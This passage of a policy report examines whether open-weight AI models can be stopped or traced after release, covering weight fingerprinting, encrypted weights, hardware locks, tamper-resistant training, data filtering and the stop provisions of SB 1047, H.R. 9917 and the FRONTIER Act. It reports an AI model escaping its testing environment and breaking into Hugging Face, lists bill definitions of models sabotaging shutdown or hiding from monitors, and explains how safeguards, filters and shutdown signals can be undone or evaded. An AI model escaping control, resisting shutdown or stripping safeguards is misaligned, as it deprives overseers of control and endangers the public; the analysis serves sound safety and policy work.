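These gaps matter more as the number of derivatives grows. Qwen, which has passed one billion downloads, was the base for roughly 40 percent of new derivative models on Hugging Face as of July 2026, according to the National Law Review. That figure leaves out derivatives that companies and individuals keep to themselves.

Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out that people have made hundreds of versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss alone without safeguards. They argue for stricter release standards, but their figures are consistent with the survey by Casper and colleagues. Some of these versions must be near-duplicates that few people use, so the totals better measure how easily people make such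 models than how much harm the models do.

The totals also leave out safeguards weakened by accident. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards. The framework, produced jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, also notes that one person's altered version can spread to many users, most of whom would never have made the change themselves.

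### Tracing where a model came from

An order that covers every model derived from the original is easy to apply when a modified copy's page lists the model it came from. Someone who wanted to evade the order would publish the copy without that information.

One way to identify a modified copy is to compare its weights with the original's. Models trained separately from random starting values end up with unrelated weights, while a fine-tuned copy's weights stay close to its parent's. Casper and colleagues describe research that has reconstructed family trees of models from the weights alone, and statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently. Checking one suspected pair takes little computation. Mapping a whole platform like Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of comparisons, and users may upload thousands of new models every day.

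Methods for tracing a model's origin mostly assume that it has one parent. They don't yet handle merged models, and they cannot measure how much each of several parents contributed. They also struggle with distilled models, whose design may differ from the teacher's, and with models whose origin someone has tried to hide. Casper and colleagues stress that users of these tools must allow for false matches and missed ones, but do not give accuracy rates. A regulator would want those rates before accusing a company of running a forbidden model.

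A developer can also mark a model before release. Some watermarks are patterns that software adds while the model produces text, and a user who runs the model can switch that software off. Others are in the weights, either as a faint numerical signature or as an unusual response to particular inputs. These last longer, but evaluations that Casper and colleagues cite found that current watermarks for attributing a model's output can become undetectable after compression, fine-tuning, merging or pruning (removing some of the weights). Some signatures in the weights resist removal much better, though distillation or several modifications in a row can still defeat them.

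Few developers appear to be trying to trace derivatives of their models. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of ten of the most widely downloaded open-weight model families of 2025, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss, and found no mention of a method for doing so. Some developers may use one without reporting it.

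## Whether a stop can be built into the weights

Tracing tools can show that someone has a copy of a model, but somebody must then persuade or force the holder to switch it off. Several proposals would avoid this by building a control into the published file, so that it travels with every copy. Some would let someone other than the holder stop a copy, by encrypting the weights, tying them to approved hardware or training the model to respond to a shutdown signal. Others would only make a copy less dangerous, by training the model to resist harmful changes or keeping dangerous material out of its training data, and the holder could go on running it indefinitely.

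### Encrypted weights and a key

A developer can encrypt the weights before publishing them, so that the file is useless without a key. Tse and colleagues describe schemes in which the accelerator manages the key and nobody can run or modify the model until an authorised decryption step is complete.

If Z.ai had published GLM-5.2 this way, a hosting provider would still download the file, but its accelerators would have to contact Z.ai's licence server, prove that they were genuine, and receive a key that worked for a limited time, such as a day. They would decrypt the weights inside protected memory that the provider's staff could not read. To stop GLM-5.2 everywhere, Z.ai would stop renewing keys.

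This would remove the hardest of the four conditions for a stop. Z.ai would not need to know where the copies were, because every working copy would have to contact its server. A stored backup would be unreadable without a key. Z.ai would also need no authority over a holder abroad, because it could withhold the key.

The developer would have to choose how long each key lasts. With a thirty-day key, a clinic with an unreliable connection could keep working through an outage, but a criminal could also keep using the model for up to thirty days after a stop order. With a one-hour key, a stop would take effect within an hour, but a fault at the licence server could cut off every user in the world just as quickly.

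Tse and colleagues call such methods conceptually promising, but say nobody has yet demonstrated them on a frontier model. One weakness is that the accelerator must decrypt the weights to use them. If even one holder found a way to copy them at that point, anyone could then share the copy over BitTorrent as an ordinary file, so the protection would have to hold on every machine for as long as the model mattered. A holder could also distil the model into a new one while the key still worked, without breaking the encryption.

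Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted answer, so the weights would never need to be decrypted. Casper and colleagues describe a release in which the developer publishes an encrypted model and only the developer can encrypt the inputs. Users would run the model on their own machines but would have to send each prompt to the developer first, so the developer could stop every copy by refusing to encrypt any more prompts. But existing software can in practice handle only models with tens of millions of weights, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is more than a thousand times larger.

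A developer could also publish most of a model and keep the remaining layers (successive stages of its calculation) on its own server. Switching off the server would then stop every copy. But a language model produces one token at a time, and each token would require an exchange with the server, which slows the model down. Attackers have also easily reconstructed small withheld portions in tests on small models. Casper and colleagues say researchers do not yet understand how the resources needed for reconstruction change with the size of the model or the share withheld.

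### Weights tied to approved hardware

*Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024) explores ways to make a model hard to use on machines its owner has not approved. Clifford and Saravanan wanted to protect companies' trade secrets, but the same methods could in principle limit who can run a published model.

One of their approaches makes the model incompatible with quantization, which rounds weights to fewer bits, so nobody can shrink it this way to fit a smaller machine. A 120-billion-weight model fits on one 80-gigabyte accelerator at 4 bits per weight. If it needed 16 bits per weight, it would take up 240 gigabytes and need at least three accelerators. The other approach ties the model to a measurable feature of the chip, such as the number of clock cycles it needs for an arithmetic operation. A chip of a different design may need a different number, and the model would then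 not work properly.

Clifford and Saravanan report that both approaches are feasible, add negligible overhead and significantly restrict use on unauthorised hardware. But they describe such use as inconvenient, not impossible, and acknowledge that someone could get round the lock with specialised hardware or a major adjustment to the model. The inconvenience may be enough to deter a business rival, but it would matter less to someone willing to buy extra accelerators.

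A lock also gives the developer no way to stop a model once it is on an approved machine, because it controls only which machines can run the model. Stopping it would require the machine to keep checking for permission, which would bring back the licence server and its keys. A government could order chip makers to build in such a check, but the control would then be on the chip and apply to whatever model its owner loaded.

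Casper and colleagues note that companies already use hardware locks to protect ordinary software, but they doubt that developers could easily do the same for open-weight models, which people constantly change and move between machines. They also think the need for specialised secure hardware may shut out developers with less money. They expect hardware locks to help, at best, in niche applications.

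### A trained response to a shutdown signal

A developer could train a model to stop answering whenever a secret phrase appears in its input. This is feasible, since some watermarks already work by making a model respond unusually to particular inputs. But the developer has no way to send the phrase to a model on a private computer, which processes only the text its holder gives it.

A model that searches the web is a partial exception, because the developer could put the phrase on many web pages and wait for copies of the model to come across it. But anyone who learned the phrase could disable other people's systems, for example by putting it in an email that a hospital's assistant would process. A holder could also filter the phrase out of incoming text. If the model were trained to stop after a certain date instead, the holder could give it a false date, because the model gets the date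 from the holder's computer.

The trained response also has to survive later training, and trained refusals have a poor record of doing so. Tse and colleagues report that a few harmful examples are enough to undo safety training. A planted stop might last longer if nobody knew about it, but a publicly known one would give attackers a clear target.

A holder who would leave the model's response to a stop signal in place would probably also switch the model off if the developer emailed to ask. The signal might help that holder if the model were running as an autonomous agent and kept working after an ordinary instruction to stop, though the holder could usually just close the program.

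### Whether a working stop can leave the weights open

Casper and colleagues do not count split models, hardware locks or homomorphic encryption as open-weight releases in the usual sense, because users cannot independently run the full model. This suggests that any control that lets someone else stop a copy works by taking away the independent use that makes the weights open.

The claim is nearly true by definition, because if a developer can stop someone's copy, that person depends on the developer not to stop it. A more useful question is how much of the value of open weights a keyed scheme could preserve.

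Protected memory could preserve some of the benefits of open weights. A hospital could run the model on its own servers without patients' records leaving the building, and several hosting providers could compete to offer the same model. But Tse and colleagues also list offline use, adaptation to neglected languages and research into how models work among the benefits. Some of that research needs direct access to the weights, which protected memory would prevent, and anyone who wanted to fine-tune the model would need permission. June's switch-off gave other countries renewed reason to depend less on American technology, and a model that needed a key from a server in California would not help them much with that.

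If organisations in several countries shared control of the key, and a majority had to agree before anyone could stop the model, users would be protected from a single company or government but would still depend on the group. A group designed to act slowly might be safer against abuse but less useful in an emergency.

Hardware-locked weights come closest to being an exception to the claim that open weights cannot be stopped. If anyone could buy an approved machine and run the model on it offline, the model would be nearly open for those buyers. But nobody could stop their copies, because they would run offline.

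A more promising compromise is to separate a model's dangerous abilities from the rest. A developer can train a model so that its knowledge of a dangerous subject collects in a small group of weights, then remove those weights before publication. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that this can produce two models, one with the dangerous ability for trusted users and one without it. If the developer offered the full model only as a hosted service, it could stop that service at any time. Nobody could stop the published version, but it would lack the ability that caused most concern. Tse and colleagues say researchers have demonstrated this approach only at small scale. A user could also try to teach the published version what the developer had removed, which is the problem the remaining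 proposals try to solve.

### Training a model to resist harmful changes

In 2023 Henderson and colleagues proposed "self-destructing models", which were meant to be harder to turn to harmful uses. The models do not erase themselves. Like others of its type, the method simulates attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that later attacks make less progress. In 2024 Tamirisa and colleagues published TAR, a method of this type designed for open-weight language models.

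*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) reports that two other research groups later tested models trained with TAR and found that they struggled to resist fine-tuning. The method also made the models' writing less fluent and weakened unrelated abilities. One of those groups, Qi and colleagues, warned in 2024 that the usual tests could make safeguards look more durable than they were.

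O'Brien and colleagues tested another method, circuit breaking, in more detail. It adjusts a finished model so that its internal values become scrambled when it processes a dangerous topic. An earlier comparison had found circuit breaking the best available method for resisting tampering. The researchers also tried a version that trained the model against simulated interference with its internal values. At first, both versions suppressed the model's knowledge better than data filtering did on multiple-choice questions about potentially dangerous biology. But the protection quickly weakened when the team fine-tuned the models on ordinary text unrelated to biology.

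Researchers who propose these defences often report that they withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers ran the attacks, the best defences lasted only several hundred steps. A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model processes a small batch of examples. The few methods that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

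A related approach, unlearning, trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge. Tse and colleagues say that current methods tend to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has brought it back.

Unlike users of a hosted model, an attacker with the weights can start again from the original file if fine-tuning ruins the model. A "self-destructing" model therefore destroys only the copy being fine-tuned. Even if the defence worked perfectly, the attacker could still run the unmodified model indefinitely and use any dangerous ability the developer had missed.

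### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Data filtering takes effect before the model has learned anything. O'Brien and colleagues from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford tested it by training several language models with 6.9 billion weights each. They trained one on unfiltered text and others on the same text without the documents about biology that could help someone cause harm.

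The team used another language model to draw up a list of suspicious terms from 24,453 scientific documents. Software then flagged every training document with two or more of the terms. The strictest filter removed all the flagged documents, about 8 percent of the main training documents. A looser version passed some of them to a classifier, which could restore harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training.

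On fill-in questions that served as a harmless stand-in for dangerous biological knowledge, the filtered models scored no better than chance, and the researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities. The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as models protected after training.

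O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not a large amount of fine-tuning. Anyone able to run a hundred steps can almost certainly run thousands more. They suggest that the main obstacle may be collecting good training material, since preparing the datasets and questions for their tests cost more than $200,000. Maiwald and colleagues later estimated, without repeating the experiment, that the computing needed to undo the filter would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable data. By their calculation, one of the longest attacks would take about ten hours on an Nvidia H200, a newer accelerator than the H100, at roughly $5 an hour.

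In their own experiment, Maiwald and colleagues, who included AISI researchers, trained protein language models, which learn patterns in the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins. The models had between 8 million and 3 billion weights, and the team removed viral proteins from the training data for some of them. They then tested how well each model predicted the effects of mutations. For viral proteins, the correlation between predictions and laboratory measurements rose by 0.196 from the smallest unfiltered model to the largest, but by only 0.071 across the filtered models. Both kinds of model improved by about 0.23 on other proteins, so the filter was selective. Its effect was uneven, however. In one of the largest filtered models, a single family of viruses accounted for about three-quarters of the loss in the ability to predict viral sequences.

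The researchers then fine-tuned filtered models on the material they had removed. Even in the most expensive case, restoring the lost performance took between 12 and 20 hours on a single H100 and cost $47 to $79. Training the largest model took about 5,700 × 10¹⁸ operations by the European Commission's approximation of 6 × P × D. Restoring its viral performance took between 14 × 10¹⁸ and 24 × 10¹⁸, which is less than half of 1 percent as many and far below the Commission's one-third line. The removed sequences were also already in a research database, so the work of preparing material, which O'Brien and colleagues hoped would slow attackers, mattered much less here.

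As Tse and colleagues write, a user cannot reactivate a capability the model never learned, but a user with the right data can teach it to the model.

### Whether filtering lasts longer in larger models

The models in these experiments are much smaller than the leading open-weight models, so we need to know how the effort of undoing a filter changes with size. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens as well as whole documents from the training data, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens of fine-tuning to undo the strictest token filter as to undo unlearning. The advantage of filtering over unlearning grew with model size. But larger models needed less fine-tuning to recover the filtered knowledge,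 relative to the computing used to train them.

Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite in one of their tests. Larger protein models needed a larger fraction of their original training to regain the ability to predict viral sequences. But all the models were trained on the same number of tokens, and they worked with proteins instead of words, so the two results may not conflict. Neither result supports a confident estimate for a model with hundreds of billions of weights.

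In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to strengthen filtering by suppressing the unwanted knowledge throughout training. They also used medicine as a stand-in. They removed the documents with the most medical content, up to 20 percent of the text, and trained the model on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, making the model worse at predicting medical text.

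They then measured how many tokens of medical research text an attacker would need to make each model predict such text as well as an unfiltered model does. The table gives the results in millions of tokens. The unlearning method, RMU, pushes the model's internal values towards random ones when the model processes the unwanted topic.

| Weights in the model | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then unlearning | Document filtering with suppression |
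|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

For the largest model, the attack took about 20 times as long with suppression as with filtering alone, and suppression cost little general ability. The benefit also grew with model size, which is encouraging for larger models. But Glarou and Jaggi trained each model on only about 20 tokens per weight, or roughly 20 billion tokens for the largest, and an attacker needed to fine-tune that model on only about one ten-thousandth as much text. After a longer attack, the suppressed model was still worse than the filtered one at answering medical questions. Glarou and Jaggi chose the most effective attack settings for each model, which makes the comparison fairer, but they were testing their own method,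 and earlier defences often looked weaker once other researchers attacked them.

### What filtering cannot remove

A model can use information it never learned if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-specialist would find hard without help and easy with the relevant scientific abstract. Their filtered models answered these questions well when given the abstract. Combining filtering with circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. Many current models can search the web, so filtering may add little protection when the information is easy to find online.

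O'Brien and colleagues think filtering can remove precise scientific knowledge because that knowledge comes from a small share of the training documents. Filtering seems much less effective against general tendencies, such as writing abusive text or agreeing to harmful requests. Results also depend on how developers filter. Casper and colleagues report that one form of filtering was ineffective when OpenAI's researchers tested it on gpt-oss.

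Cybersecurity is probably an even harder case. Casper and colleagues call it an open question whether filtering can limit abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, as attacking computer systems is to defending them. The ability behind the June letter is of this kind. Removing everything a model could learn about software flaws would also make it less useful to people who fix them.

### How the UK AI Security Institute rates the techniques

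In August 2025, AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* rated the main protective techniques. The ratings are the best guesses of technical researchers on the institute's safeguards team, who expected that further research might change them. The team considered training data curation, which includes filtering, and full-access audits to be two of the most important techniques. In a full-access audit, testers examine the weights and can modify the model to see what a malicious user could make it do, as in a worst-case fine-tuning test.

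| Technique | AISI's assessment |
|---|---|
| Training data curation | Among the two most important; reduces the risk of a release |
| Full-access audits | Among the two most important; measure the risk before a release |
| Tamper-resistant fine-tuning | Dozens of training examples can undo current methods in minutes |
| Tracing and watermarking weights | Possible to evade with some effort, but useful in the way fingerprints are |
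| Filters supplied with the model | Trivial to disable, but useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse |
| Staged release and checks on users | Let the developer monitor use and grant access selectively |
| Withdrawing and replacing a model | Cannot reverse a release, but can slow the model's spread |
| Not releasing the weights of a high-risk model | A strong defence against many later risks |

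None of these techniques lets a developer stop a copy that someone has already downloaded. AISI's list also does not include hardware locks or encrypted weights with a licence server.

The high rating for data curation was reasonable in 2025, when AISI could cite a study in which filtering resisted fine-tuning more than ten times as well as safeguards added later. On 26 October 2026, after its researchers had worked on the protein experiments, AISI described filtering in those models as effective and selective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". Filtering may still be the best safeguard a developer can build into published weights, but audits matter more because it can be undone cheaply. Testers can remove a safeguard and measure what remains, so an audit does not depend on the safeguard surviving. Its findings are most useful while the developer can still decide not to publish.

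## What stop laws require, and whose copies they reach

No developer can yet stop a copy of its open-weight model on somebody else's computer, so nobody could obey a law that demanded it. California legislators narrowed SB 1047's shutdown duty to cover only the copies a developer controls. Members of the US Congress have since proposed two bills that would let officials order a stop, and the European Union's AI Act uses the language of product recalls for AI. Whether each measure covers downloaded copies depends on its wording about who must act and what they must stop.

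### How California narrowed "full shutdown"

Legislators amended SB 1047 ten times between March and August 2024, according to Legiplex's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024). Before June, the bill defined a full shutdown as stopping the model, every copy of it and every derivative on any machine in the "custody, control, or possession of a person".

The words "a person" were ambiguous. If they meant the developer, it had to be able to stop only the copies it held, but if they meant anyone, a developer that published its weights would have needed a way to stop even a copy on a student's laptop. The blogger thezvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, favoured the narrow reading and thought legislators had intended it all along.

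On 5 June legislators replaced "a person" with the developer of the original model or anyone operating a computing cluster. To count as a cluster, an installation needed a capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, which takes tens of thousands of H100s. On a literal reading, a full shutdown still went beyond the developer's own machines to include copies on a big cloud company's cluster. A second paragraph therefore left out any model whose licence was neither granted at the licensor's discretion nor separately negotiated. GLM-5.2's MIT licence is of this kind, since everyone who downloads the model gets the same terms and Z.ai does not choose the recipients. A cloud company that had negotiated its own contract, as Moonshot requires of the larger businesses that sell access to K3, would have stayed within the definition.

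thezvi supported the bill and conceded that this left an open-weight model impossible to shut down. In his view, open-weight developers had won an exception from the very safety need the clause was meant to address. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, called the exclusion hard to interpret and insufficient.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) then rewrote the definition for its hearing on 18 June. A full shutdown now meant ending the operation of "any of the following": the training of a covered model, a covered model, and all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer. The committee wanted to let developers build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trains or runs a model, so that the model would need no switch. It also wanted to exclude derivatives beyond the developer's control. In its analysis, the committee assured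 open-source developers that the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

The committee's wording had two faults. Because it said "any of", a developer could have paused a training run and claimed a full shutdown while the finished model was still serving customers. It also applied the limit "controlled by a developer" only to derivatives, not to the model itself. The bill listed an unmodified copy as a kind of derivative, so the limit probably applied to downloaded copies, but this was not spelled out. The California Legislature corrected both faults in the text it passed at the end of August.

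| Version in 2024 | What had to stop | Whose copies |
|---|---|---|
| Before 5 June | The model, with all copies and derivatives | Those held by "a person", without specifying whom |
| 5 June | The same, except under standard licences that nobody negotiated | Those of the original developer and of operators of large clusters |
| Committee text, 18 June | Any of: training, the model, its derivatives | Derivatives only if the developer controls them; no limit stated for the model |
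| Final text, August | All of: training, the model, its derivatives | Only those a developer controls |

### What was left of the duty

Under the final text, a developer had to be able to carry out a full shutdown "promptly", and had to have this ability before it began training. Its written safety protocol had to describe in detail the conditions under which it would shut the model down, so the developer chose those conditions. When it shut a model down, it had to consider whether doing so could disrupt critical infrastructure.

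The June draft also would have let the state's Attorney General ask a court to order a full shutdown, or the deletion of the model and its weights, after harm or in the face of an imminent threat to public safety. The order would have applied to the person responsible for the violation. The draft would have required operators of large clusters to be able to shut down any resources a customer was using to train a covered model, so a second company could have stopped a training run. Neither power would have reached finished copies that other people had already downloaded.

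The bill did not define "controlled". Anthropic's Fable 5 also ran on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Anthropic took it down there in June 2026, so a court would probably have treated copies like those as controlled. It is less clear how a court would have treated a copy that a customer ran on its own servers under a contract with the developer. The earlier drafts covered computers "remotely provided by agreement", but the final text dropped those words.

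The final text required developers to report the theft, inadvertent release or escape of a covered model's weights as a safety incident. If such weights had leaked as LLaMA's did in 2023, the developer would have had to tell the Attorney General, but the shutdown duty would not have extended to the copies on BitTorrent, which the developer did not control.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, so no developer had to build a shutdown capability under it. He objected mainly that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller ones could be just as dangerous in some uses.

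### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026. The announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026), gave two recent events as reasons: an OpenAI model had escaped its testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, and the Commerce Department had "awkwardly" used an export law against Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

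The bill would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days after enactment to write a rule for the companies it covers. Under the 13 July draft that Lieu published, the rule would require each company to maintain the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use that pose a risk, and shut the technology down. The department would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model's responses, disabling one of its abilities, or moving a service that depends on it to an earlier version. A company would have 15 days after learning of a serious incident to report it.

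H.R. 9917 covers any AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing at the "prevailing market price" of cloud computing in the United States. SB 1047 used the price at the start of training, but H.R. 9917 does not set a date, so a model might drop out of the law as computing gets cheaper. For example, if a model's computing cost $120 million at the time of training and prices later fell by a quarter, the same computing would cost $90 million.

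A company is a "covered entity" only if it meets all three parts of a test:

- It operates the covered technology, or a system that incorporates it.
- It makes the technology available to third parties "through a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism".
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year.

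The bill exempts anyone who operates or supplies the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

### Three firms under the three-part test

Suppose three firms, Alder, Birch and Cedar, have each trained a model using $150 million worth of computing. Alder hosts its model and keeps the weights to itself. Birch hosts its model and also publishes the weights. Cedar publishes the weights, offers no hosted service, and earns its money from advice and technical support.

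| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operates the model | Yes | Yes | Perhaps inside the company |
| Offers it through an interface or hosted service | Yes | Yes | No |
| Revenue from the model last year | $900 million | $900 million | $40 million |
| Covered entity | Yes | Yes | No |
| Copies on other people's machines | None | Every download | Every download |

Alder can comply by switching off its own servers. Cedar has no duty, even though nobody can stop its model, and it would stay outside the bill even if support contracts brought in $900 million. The two examples before the words "other similar mechanism" both describe ways of using a model that stays on the provider's computers, which counts against the argument Cedar's critics might make that those words cover a download page.

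The bill is hard to apply to Birch, which must be able to stop inference of "a covered technology of such covered entity" and to shut that technology down. The bill identifies a covered technology by the computing used to develop it, wherever it runs, so a downloaded copy is the same technology as the one on Birch's servers, and Birch would have to be able to stop it. Yet most of the surrounding provisions make sense only for a hosted service, because they concern accounts, terms of service, users' access and the allocation of computing power. Birch manages none of these for somebody who runs the model at home.

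The text doesn't settle the question. The narrow reading is better because the broad one would require something impossible of Birch while leaving Cedar alone. But the penalties would worry Birch's lawyers. The department could fine a company up to $2 million for each day it lacked the required abilities, or $730 million over a year. The maximum fine for disobeying an emergency order is $20 million a day, so 45 days of fines could equal the $900 million that Birch earned from the model. Officials would have to consider the company's good faith when setting a fine, and might well excuse Birch from doing the impossible, but Birch would have to decide whether to publish before it knew whether they would. Adding California's phrase "controlled by a developer" would remove the doubt.

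The revenue test is also unclear about what "such technology" covers. A company might earn billions from a hosted flagship model and nothing from a second large model that it gives away. If officials applied the test to each model separately, the free one would fall outside the duty.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could change these results. The bill directs the Secretary to update the definitions of covered entity and covered technology by rule within 90 days, and every year after that. One factor to consider is "the manner in which the model weights of such technology are made available", but the bill doesn't specify which way this should count. A Secretary worried about copies that nobody can stop could use it to bring Cedar in, while one who thought the duty pointless for published weights could use it to exempt Birch's model. Lisa Klaassen and Frazier warned in *Who, If Anyone,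 Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Lawfare, 20 October 2026) that it remains dangerously unclear what a kill switch would shut off.

The test can also reach companies that did not develop the model. Lieu's announcement describes the bill as a duty on developers, but a cloud company that hosted Cedar's model and earned $500 million from it would meet all three conditions. It would then need to be able to stop its own copy, which it can do. The bill could therefore cover the most heavily used copies of a published model, if a single host earned enough from them. The cloud company might be able to argue from the phrase "of such covered entity" that the technology was Cedar's and not its own.

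### When Homeland Security could order a stop

Under the bill, an emergency order requires a finding that a "covered incident" has already happened. Such incidents include sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a model down, a model hiding its abilities or actions from a monitoring system, and a model pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend. They also include unintended conduct by a model that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. Events during structured testing do not count.

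Officials could probably not have used this power against Fable 5 in June 2026. Amazon's researchers had shown what the model could do when prompted in a particular way, and neither side described a death, a large loss or a model out of control. The Hugging Face break-in fits the definition better, though OpenAI might have argued that it began in a test. The definition is aimed mainly at models that misbehave on their own. If a criminal downloads Birch's model and deliberately uses it for an attack, he is himself the operator, so it isn't obvious that the attack would be "unintended by a developer or operator".

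A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify the model's operators and users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The department must then check compliance by audit, remote data, inspection or forensic examination. Of the four conditions for a stop, this is the one that outsiders could only partly confirm in June.

The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but must obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary has not answered within five days, the request fails. The company may also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order.

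### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced their own bill on the same day with four other members from both parties. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, is mostly about transparency, audits and incident reports. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Rep. Obernolte's office, the sponsors presented it as a way to replace a patchwork of state rules with one national standard. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model, but the bill would impose no general duty to maintain a kill switch.

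The Secretary of Commerce would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm would have to come from the model helping to make or release a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Unlike Homeland Security under H.R. 9917, Commerce could act before anything had gone wrong.

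The power applies to any "frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The bill sets revenue thresholds for its heavier reporting duties but not for emergency orders. Cedar, which H.R. 9917 does not cover at all, would be subject to emergency orders if its model passed the computing threshold.

The bill also deals with published weights more directly than H.R. 9917 does. It defines deploying a model as making it available to others "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". That covers publishing weights, so Commerce could forbid a developer to publish them. The bill lists the release of weights as an example of a "substantial modification" that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The developer would have to publish a report on the model, including the results of its risk assessments,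 no later than the release. Developers' duty to secure their weights covers only "nonpublic" ones.

### How long an order lasts

An emergency order would start as a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. Commerce would normally have to notify the developer first and give it a chance to fix the problem, but could skip both steps if the danger was too imminent. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. If the developer requested a hearing within ten days of receiving the order, the Secretary would have to decide the matter within 30 days of the request, and the provisional order would end seven days after that decision unless it had already lapsed.

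While a provisional order is in force, the Secretary may replace it with a final order, which requires a written finding that includes its factual basis. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary may renew it for up to 90 days at a time, as often as needed, but only with a new finding based on the facts at the time of renewal. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $10 million per day, and wilful violations are crimes.

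Suppose Cedar plans to publish its weights on 1 March and receives a provisional order on 28 February. The order can block publication until 14 April at the latest. If Commerce issues a final order that day, the suspension runs to 13 July and can continue after that only with a new finding. No outsider has a copy during this time, so the order fully achieves its purpose. If the same order arrives on 2 March instead, Cedar has to take down its page, but the people who downloaded the model on 1 March keep their copies.

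### Models the order covers and people it binds

An emergency order covers the model it names and, unless Commerce decides otherwise, any model made by modifying that model's weights. The bill lists fine-tuning, quantization, pruning and merging among such modifications. This rule of descent has no automatic exemption for versions that have lost the dangerous ability, but Commerce could add one to an order.

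The bill goes further on distillation. An order also covers any model that learned "in substantial part" from the named model's outputs, weights or internal values, if someone develops it after the developer receives the order. Distilled models that already exist by then are not covered unless Commerce names them. The clause would close the distillation loophole, but it would also cover harmless distilled models unless Commerce exempted them individually.

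An order binds a much shorter list of people: the developer, its affiliates and their successors, and anyone who knows of the order and "acts in concert or participation" with them in the suspended activity. The phrase resembles the federal court rule on injunctions, which courts have generally applied to people who help a defendant evade an order, not to strangers acting independently. Hugging Face would probably have to remove Cedar's own download page once it knew of the order, because serving the files would be taking part in Cedar's deployment. The order would not bind a researcher in Ohio who had downloaded and fine-tuned the model before the order and had no dealings with Cedar, even though it covers the researcher's model.

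Commerce could not send the researcher a separate order, because section 8 allows orders only against frontier developers. The same limit protects a hosting provider that has never trained a large model. It would probably not protect a big technology company that has trained one, because the bill refers to a frontier developer's deployment of "a frontier model" and does not require the model to be its own. Under that wording, Commerce could order such a company to stop hosting Cedar's model on its cloud, while a smaller competitor could keep selling access to the same weights.

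### If Congress passed both bills

Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials, including the President, could use only section 8 to restrict a developer's frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly referred to that section. Had the Act been in force, Commerce would have had to stop Fable 5 on those grounds with a reasoned order under section 8, rather than an export letter, and send the order to Congress within three days. An order may cover particular categories of people, so Commerce could still have restricted use by foreigners alone, and Anthropic would have faced the same difficulty as in June.

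The rule would also complicate H.R. 9917, which does not mention section 8. Homeland Security would presumably argue that it was responding to an incident that had already happened, not to an imminent risk. But a model out of control is often both, and a court would have to decide which department had the power.

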